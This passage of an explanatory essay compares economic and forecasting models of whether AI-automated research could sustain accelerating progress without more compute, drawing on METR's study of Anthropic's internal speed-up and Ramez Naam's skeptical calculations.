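Most of these forecasters take growth in compute as an input from outside the model, or assume there is none. But better AI can lead to more compute by earning money to buy chips or by helping to design better ones. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model such connections in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). Tadepalli describes the result as an economy-wide feedback loop in which AI is one sector. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, represent the economy as a network of arrows. Each arrow stands for an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one small elasticity can make the whole loop weak.

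Software and chips can each speed up the other, even when software could not keep accelerating alone. For example, suppose λ is 1, β is 0.72, σ is 1 and the compute weight is two-thirds. If software doubles in efficiency while the stock of chips stays fixed, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about 24%. If the stock of chips doubles as well, the company can run twice as many experiments and AI researchers, and the growth rate ends up 53% higher than at the start. Suppose also that AI companies can then afford to buy 2.3 times as many new chips a year. Because their stock of chips is twice as large, its percentage growth rate is 1.15 times what it was.

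When compute is held constant, extra revenue can't buy more chips, and better chip designs have no effect because nobody manufactures them. This leaves only the software feedback loop. A forecast of explosive growth from a model with all the feedback loops is therefore not evidence that progress would accelerate on fixed compute. Similarly, someone who expects software progress to peter out on fixed chips could still expect explosive growth in an economy that keeps building more of them.

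The most pessimistic forecast, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete depends only on compute, so it includes no feedback from AI labor to AI progress. As a partial test, the paper compares models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of task length rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, along the same line for both families. This supports the assumed link between training compute and task length, but it does not test whether AI researchers could replace experimental compute, because the comparison did not vary research labor.

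### A model without experiments

Tadepalli's model, by contrast, leaves out experimental compute. The only compute it includes is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, which is fixed, as is the number of human researchers. Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough for an explosion in 49% of the simulated draws.

Because the model leaves out experiments, it addresses a narrower question, whether AI labor could sustain an acceleration if experiments were unlimited. If AI labor could not, the value of σ between labor and experiments would not matter much. In 37% of draws, AI systems take over new tasks quickly enough for an explosion, but efficiency grows too slowly. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of draws in the fastest fifth. Better data on efficiency could therefore show that an explosion is unlikely, even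 if σ has not been measured.

Fast efficiency progress alone would not show that an explosion was likely, because there could still be too few experiments. At σ = 1 with equal weights, the returns for efficiency would have to exceed 2 instead of 1, and fewer than a tenth of draws would exceed 2. With a compute weight of two-thirds, the threshold would be 3, which is above Tadepalli's entire 95% interval.

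The original 49% is not a firm upper limit either. The model never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks. It treats superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency on tasks that people can already do, so it leaves out an explosion driven mainly by taste, which the AI Futures Project considers the most likely kind. The data also cover mismatched periods, with the main efficiency estimate based on prices between April 2024 and November 2025 and the growth in research staff measured mostly from late 2022.

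### The forecasts side by side

The models use different measures of progress and start from different points, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Model | Treatment of experimental compute | Prediction in a freeze | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed, with σ = 1 | 57% chance of at least 3 years of progress in one, 18% chance of at least 10 | Software progress immediately becomes about 8 times as fast |
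| Davidson | Fixed, with σ probably slightly below 1 | 10 to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year | The ceiling on research speed is high |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Fixed, with its effect estimated from polls and judgment | About a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | AI systems become far better than people at choosing experiments |
| AI Futures Project | Limits the gain from coding, while taste raises the value of each experiment | Successive doublings get faster in 38% of runs and slower in the median case | The rate at which research taste improves |
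| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | The only input to algorithmic progress | Growth in task length eventually stops | Research labor adds nothing |
| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek | Compute can grow through feedback from the economy | Only the software loop remains | The strength of the software loop by itself |
| Tadepalli | Left out | An explosion in 49% of draws if experiments never run short | The rate of efficiency progress |

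## Has AI labor already sped up research inside the companies?

No one has directly tested these forecasts, because no leading company has stopped adding chips. AI systems took on far more of the companies' research in 2026, but compute also grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Any speedup in research could therefore be partly due to the extra chips, and the lack of one could be due to AI systems still being poor researchers rather than to a shortage of experiments.

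The increase in labor has also been too small to reveal a ceiling on research effort. With equal weights and fixed compute, five times as much labor would raise research effort 2.0-fold at σ = 0.71 and 2.2-fold at σ = 1, a difference too small to detect. The events of 2026 are therefore better evidence about how strong the feedback loop is today than about what would happen if compute were frozen and labor grew a thousandfold.

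### How much of the work do AI systems do?

Most of the public figures come from the companies themselves and measure how much work AI systems do, which is an input to research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also publishes an index of how much its model Claude contributes to its AI research. The share of work that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for this index.

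The futurist Ramez Naam points out in a September 2026 guest post for the blog Noahpinion that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completes none of them autonomously. The code figures are even harder to convert into research speed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but a researcher who used to spend a third of her time on code would work at most 1.5 times as fast if she got it instantly.

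The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference rose a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it went from 0.1% to 10%, about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute moved to AI coders from other uses. If total research compute had been frozen, that could have cut the company's experiments by a tenth. But if research compute was growing 3.3-fold a year, it grew 1.8-fold in those six months, and experiments could still have grown about 1.6-fold.

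The share of chips given to AI researchers would be more informative than the growth in that share. In the earlier example of dividing fixed chips, the best share for AI researchers was half at σ = 1 but only a tenth at σ = 0.71. If a company kept raising the share well above a tenth, that would show that it expected labor to replace experiments fairly well.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

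Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures for a rough calculation of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or more chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

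Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research, r, at about 1 because efficiency, staff and compute have all been growing roughly threefold a year. They estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency raises it by 6.5 × 0.69, or about 4.5 points.

They had almost no evidence for the middle quantity, so they calculated how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional index point would have to make research about 15% more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would double research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

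To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%, and with fixed inputs the next doubling would take longer.

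The 9% estimate is probably too high for the period as a whole. It comes from a staff survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a company publishes on a new model), and Cunningham and colleagues think staff very likely overestimated their gains. The staff were also rating Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized that report's staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

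Even an accurate answer would overstate the gain in research effort, because labor is only one input. If experimental compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, quadrupling labor raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% for each index point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the answer depends on which one is used. The table keeps their other inputs fixed.

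| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

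A 9% gain per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration under the highest estimate, but far too little under the lowest, which leaves out most of the gains that depend on scale.

The figure of 6.5 has a related problem. It comes from the relationship between the index and training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise capability in exactly the same way as more compute. They give an extreme case in which this fails:

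capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, then add nothing until the company trains with more compute. If AI worked like this, a compute freeze would eventually stop progress however good the researchers were. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute, and in a freeze they could look for other methods.

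Cunningham and colleagues still think the loop is getting stronger. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite this calculation and conclude that the gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold. In Anthropic's tests of research judgment, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

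### Has progress itself become faster?

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of this question. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

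CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. METR warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

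Anthropic's estimates were lower until shortly before the study appeared. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, recounts that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7-fold. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

Public models alone give much weaker evidence of an acceleration. Naam saw no sign of one in September. thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but grants that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its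 index to early 2024, before AI systems were doing much of the research. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so its 1.9-fold speed-up is in addition to that earlier change.

A 1.9-fold rise in the overall pace of progress would mean that software progress sped up even more. If half of earlier progress came from growth in training compute, and that half continued at the same rate, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have made software progress about 2.4 times as fast.

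Suppose that research effort did rise 2.8-fold relative to its earlier trend, that experimental compute stayed on trend, and that the two inputs have equal weight. The formula then gives the extra labor this would have taken:

| σ | Extra labor needed for 2.8 times the research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 17-fold |
| 0.83 | 10-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold |
| 2.58 | 5-fold |

In METR's informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that figure is accurate, it suggests a σ a little below 1. But METR considered the answers very weak evidence, and if staff reported twice their true gain, the same calculation would put σ above 1.

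### Why has progress risen less than labor?

Scarce experimental compute may be one reason a reported 12-fold gain in productivity has only about doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic suggested in 2026 that labor has limited influence, estimating that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. It takes the estimate to mean a gain of about 40-fold and guesses that 5-fold would be enough, while the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8-fold.

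If σ = 1 and overall progress is proportional to research effort, these numbers imply a weight on labor of 19% by Anthropic's estimate, 33% by the AI Futures Project's and 43% by Redwood Research's. All three weights would be higher if some progress comes from training compute, which more labor does not increase. METR's results fit the less pessimistic estimates better, because Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled when its staff were reporting a 12-fold gain, well short of 40-fold.

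METR found no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. The finding is also weak evidence about what would happen if compute were frozen, because Anthropic was still adding chips and a scarce input can slow research a great deal without stopping it.

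Some skeptics attribute much of the progress to those chips. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding doesn't fully address this objection, because it rules out faster growth only in training compute, and the spending also pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its earlier trend predicted, and compute had a weight of two-thirds, research effort would be 59% higher with no help from AI. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, note that companies don't systematically report how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, so outsiders can't check this.

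The gap could also come from tasks that AI still does badly. If AI makes half of a research project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, even with unlimited chips. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Agents have also shown poor judgment in tests of open-ended research.

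Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute at all, training would still take half as much compute as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. A company's progress would be rapid for a while and then slow down. On this explanation, it would speed up again once AI could improve the other process too, even if the company bought no more chips.

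METR's evidence gives some support to a third possibility, that AI labor affects models only after a delay. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. The AI system that staff were using in October could not have helped with a run that ended in July. If one trip around the feedback loop, Ord's generation time, takes several months, part of the effect of today's AI labor will appear only in next year's models. The estimates rose from 1.5-fold to 1.9-fold as newer models were added. A delay would produce this rise, but so would steadily improving AI researchers.

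The three explanations lead to different predictions. If delay is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up for a few months even if AI labor stops growing. If a shortage of experiments is the main cause, more or better AI coders will add less and less, and extra experimental compute will help a lot. Anthropic seems to expect compute to matter more as automation proceeds. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes fully automated AI development as progressing at a pace limited only by compute.

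### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress compared with other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The low end of that range matches Cunningham and colleagues' result after the adjustment for labor's share of research.

Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and that length was no greater in July 2026 than over the first seven months of the year. Based on benchmark scores, Naam would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but a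 gap this large is a reason for caution about any acceleration measured with benchmarks, including METR's.

He also argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each further advance takes much more money and compute. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from spending data, finding that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last.

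METR's study, which appeared after Naam wrote, is the best reply to part of this. His observation that progress had not accelerated no longer holds for Anthropic's unreleased models. The study also weakens the argument from short tasks, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save them a lot of time.

His main claim still stands, however, because a company can double its pace with a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic was getting more chips every month, and METR's study doesn't measure whether it could have kept accelerating in a freeze, without new chips.

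The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026, and he expects similar progress in AI research because it too rewards enormous persistence in trying many fairly easy ideas. But checking a formal mathematical proof takes little compute, whereas testing an idea in AI research often means training a model. With the same chips, AI can therefore try far more ideas in mathematics than in AI research, unless it learns to get its research answers from very small training runs.
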